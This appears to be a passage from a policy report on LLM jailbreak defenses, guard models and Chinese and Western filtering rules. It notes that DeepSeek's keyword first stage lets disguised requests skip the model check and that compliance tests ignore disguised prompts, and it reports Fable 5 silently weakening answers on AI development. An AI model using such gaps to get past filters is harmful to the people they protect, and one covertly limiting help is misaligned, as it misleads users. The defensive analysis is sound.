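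Anthropic's chat service uses something close to self-reminder. Its published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a notice that Anthropic may add reminders to a conversation, for example after a message triggers a classifier. These reminders appear only under certain conditions, whereas self-reminder surrounds every query. Anthropic doesn't credit the self-reminder paper in the prompt and could easily have arrived at the idea independently.

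Most companies reveal less than Anthropic about their prompts and filters, so their silence about a method is poor evidence that they don't use it. Even Anthropic initially concealed one safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 restricted help with developing advanced language models without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It later apologized and decided to make the restriction visible. Before then, a user who got a worse answer could not have known whether a safeguard was responsible.

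### What Chinese developers describe

DeepSeek described the filter for its chat service in its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model. The filter compares each user query with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, with instructions for judging the risk. The service can then withdraw the answer.

DeepSeek's filter is a cascade like OpenAI's, but its first check relies on keywords, so a disguised request that avoids the listed words may never reach the second check. Neither check is a method distinctive to university research. The filter protects only DeepSeek's own service, so anyone who runs R1 from its public weights has to add their own.

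Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard for other developers to use. The release shows that Alibaba can build a capable guard, but not which guard or settings protect its own chatbot. Llama Guard's weak coverage of political content helps explain why Alibaba would build its own.

TeleAI-Safety, China Telecom's testing tool, is a clearer link between a Chinese company and university defenses. It includes several of those defenses, but that doesn't show that China Telecom uses them to protect customers.

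### What Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, make companies responsible for what their public chatbots generate. A provider that discovers illegal content has to stop generating it, remove it and correct the problem, for instance by training the model further.

In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee turned these duties into a detailed checklist, TC260-003. Its main numerical requirements are:

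| What the provider needs | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | — |
| Questions for testing the content of answers | 2,000, covering 31 risks | At least 90% acceptable in a sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused in a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5% refused in a sample of 300 |

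Providers also have to check users' input with keywords, classifiers or similar methods. They should suspend a user who enters illegal material three times in a row or five times in a day. A national standard with the same general approach, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

These requirements don't measure resistance to jailbreaks. A service can answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass. More importantly, the refusal test doesn't require anyone to disguise the questions or revise them after a refusal, so a chatbot that refuses 97 percent of undisguised questions could pass even if most jailbreaks worked on it. The limit on repeated attempts would slow an attacker with one account, but only if the filter recognized the attempts.

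The 31 risks also reflect different priorities from those of the Western classifiers. They include political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers. Detailed help with a chemical weapon would also be illegal, but it isn't the test's main focus. CHILLGuard's categories are based on Chinese regulations, so the rules have at least influenced what some university groups build.

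The Chinese checklist is a stricter test of over-refusal than many academic evaluations. Its 5 percent limit on refusals applies to questions a model should answer, including some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups that a crude filter might block. Many defense papers check only general knowledge or mathematics.

### Western rules

European and American authorities have been less specific about filters. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists input and output filtering as examples of protections for the most capable models. The protections are meant to withstand jailbreaking, but the code doesn't set a refusal rate or require a particular defense.

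In the United States, the Fable 5 case showed that the government may act on a reported jailbreak without an agreed way to measure how serious it is. Afterward, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models and safeguards, and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

The draft scale has five levels. A jailbreak's rating depends on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to those abilities gets the lowest rating, however often it succeeds. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but today it would get the lowest rating because ordinary scanners detect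 the flaw.

An attack success rate doesn't measure how harmful the resulting answers are. A defense with a 2 percent rate could still let through one very damaging answer, and so allow more harm than a defense with a 20 percent rate that leaks only material that is already easy to find.

### Downloads

Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldLM and Qwen3Guard are available to download, so companies and researchers can use them without telling anyone. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, displays each model's downloads over the previous 30 days. These counts can show whether interest is rising, but they are a poor measure of how many people a guard protects, because a company could download a model once and use it to screen millions of conversations. Automated testing can also inflate the counts, since a program that downloads a model every night adds to the total each time.

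Age and size also affect any comparison of downloads. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard each come in several versions, so the result depends on whether one adds up the downloads of all versions. A small version may get more downloads because it runs on cheaper hardware. Licenses matter too, since researchers could download CHILLGuard often even though its license rules out commercial products.

Published tests give more direct evidence of use, though only by researchers. Teams in both China and the West have run Llama Guard and WildGuard, and developers have compared several newer guards with Qwen3Guard. Researchers also use Llama Guard as a judge, and downloading it for that purpose would look the same as downloading it to protect a chatbot.

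### Baselines and citations

Self-reminder is one of the most widely reused defenses with Chinese involvement. At least five later defenses, from goal prioritization to JBShield, were compared with it, and three of the Chinese testing tools include it. It needs only a few sentences of text, which makes it easy to add to a test and a convenient baseline for a new method to beat. Frequent comparisons therefore don't show that researchers consider it the best choice.

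Groups at Tsinghua and in Shanghai have also tested Circuit Breakers, which was developed in the West. Some other papers report breaking it, and each of those adds to its citation count just as a report of successful deployment would.

Citation counts also favor older papers. Self-reminder appeared in 2023 and Circuit Breakers in 2024, so a fair comparison would count citations over the same length of time after each was published. Even then, it would measure attention from researchers rather than use of the defenses. Few companies write papers about the filters they run, and those that do may cite the research that first suggested an idea, a later paper that improved it, or neither.
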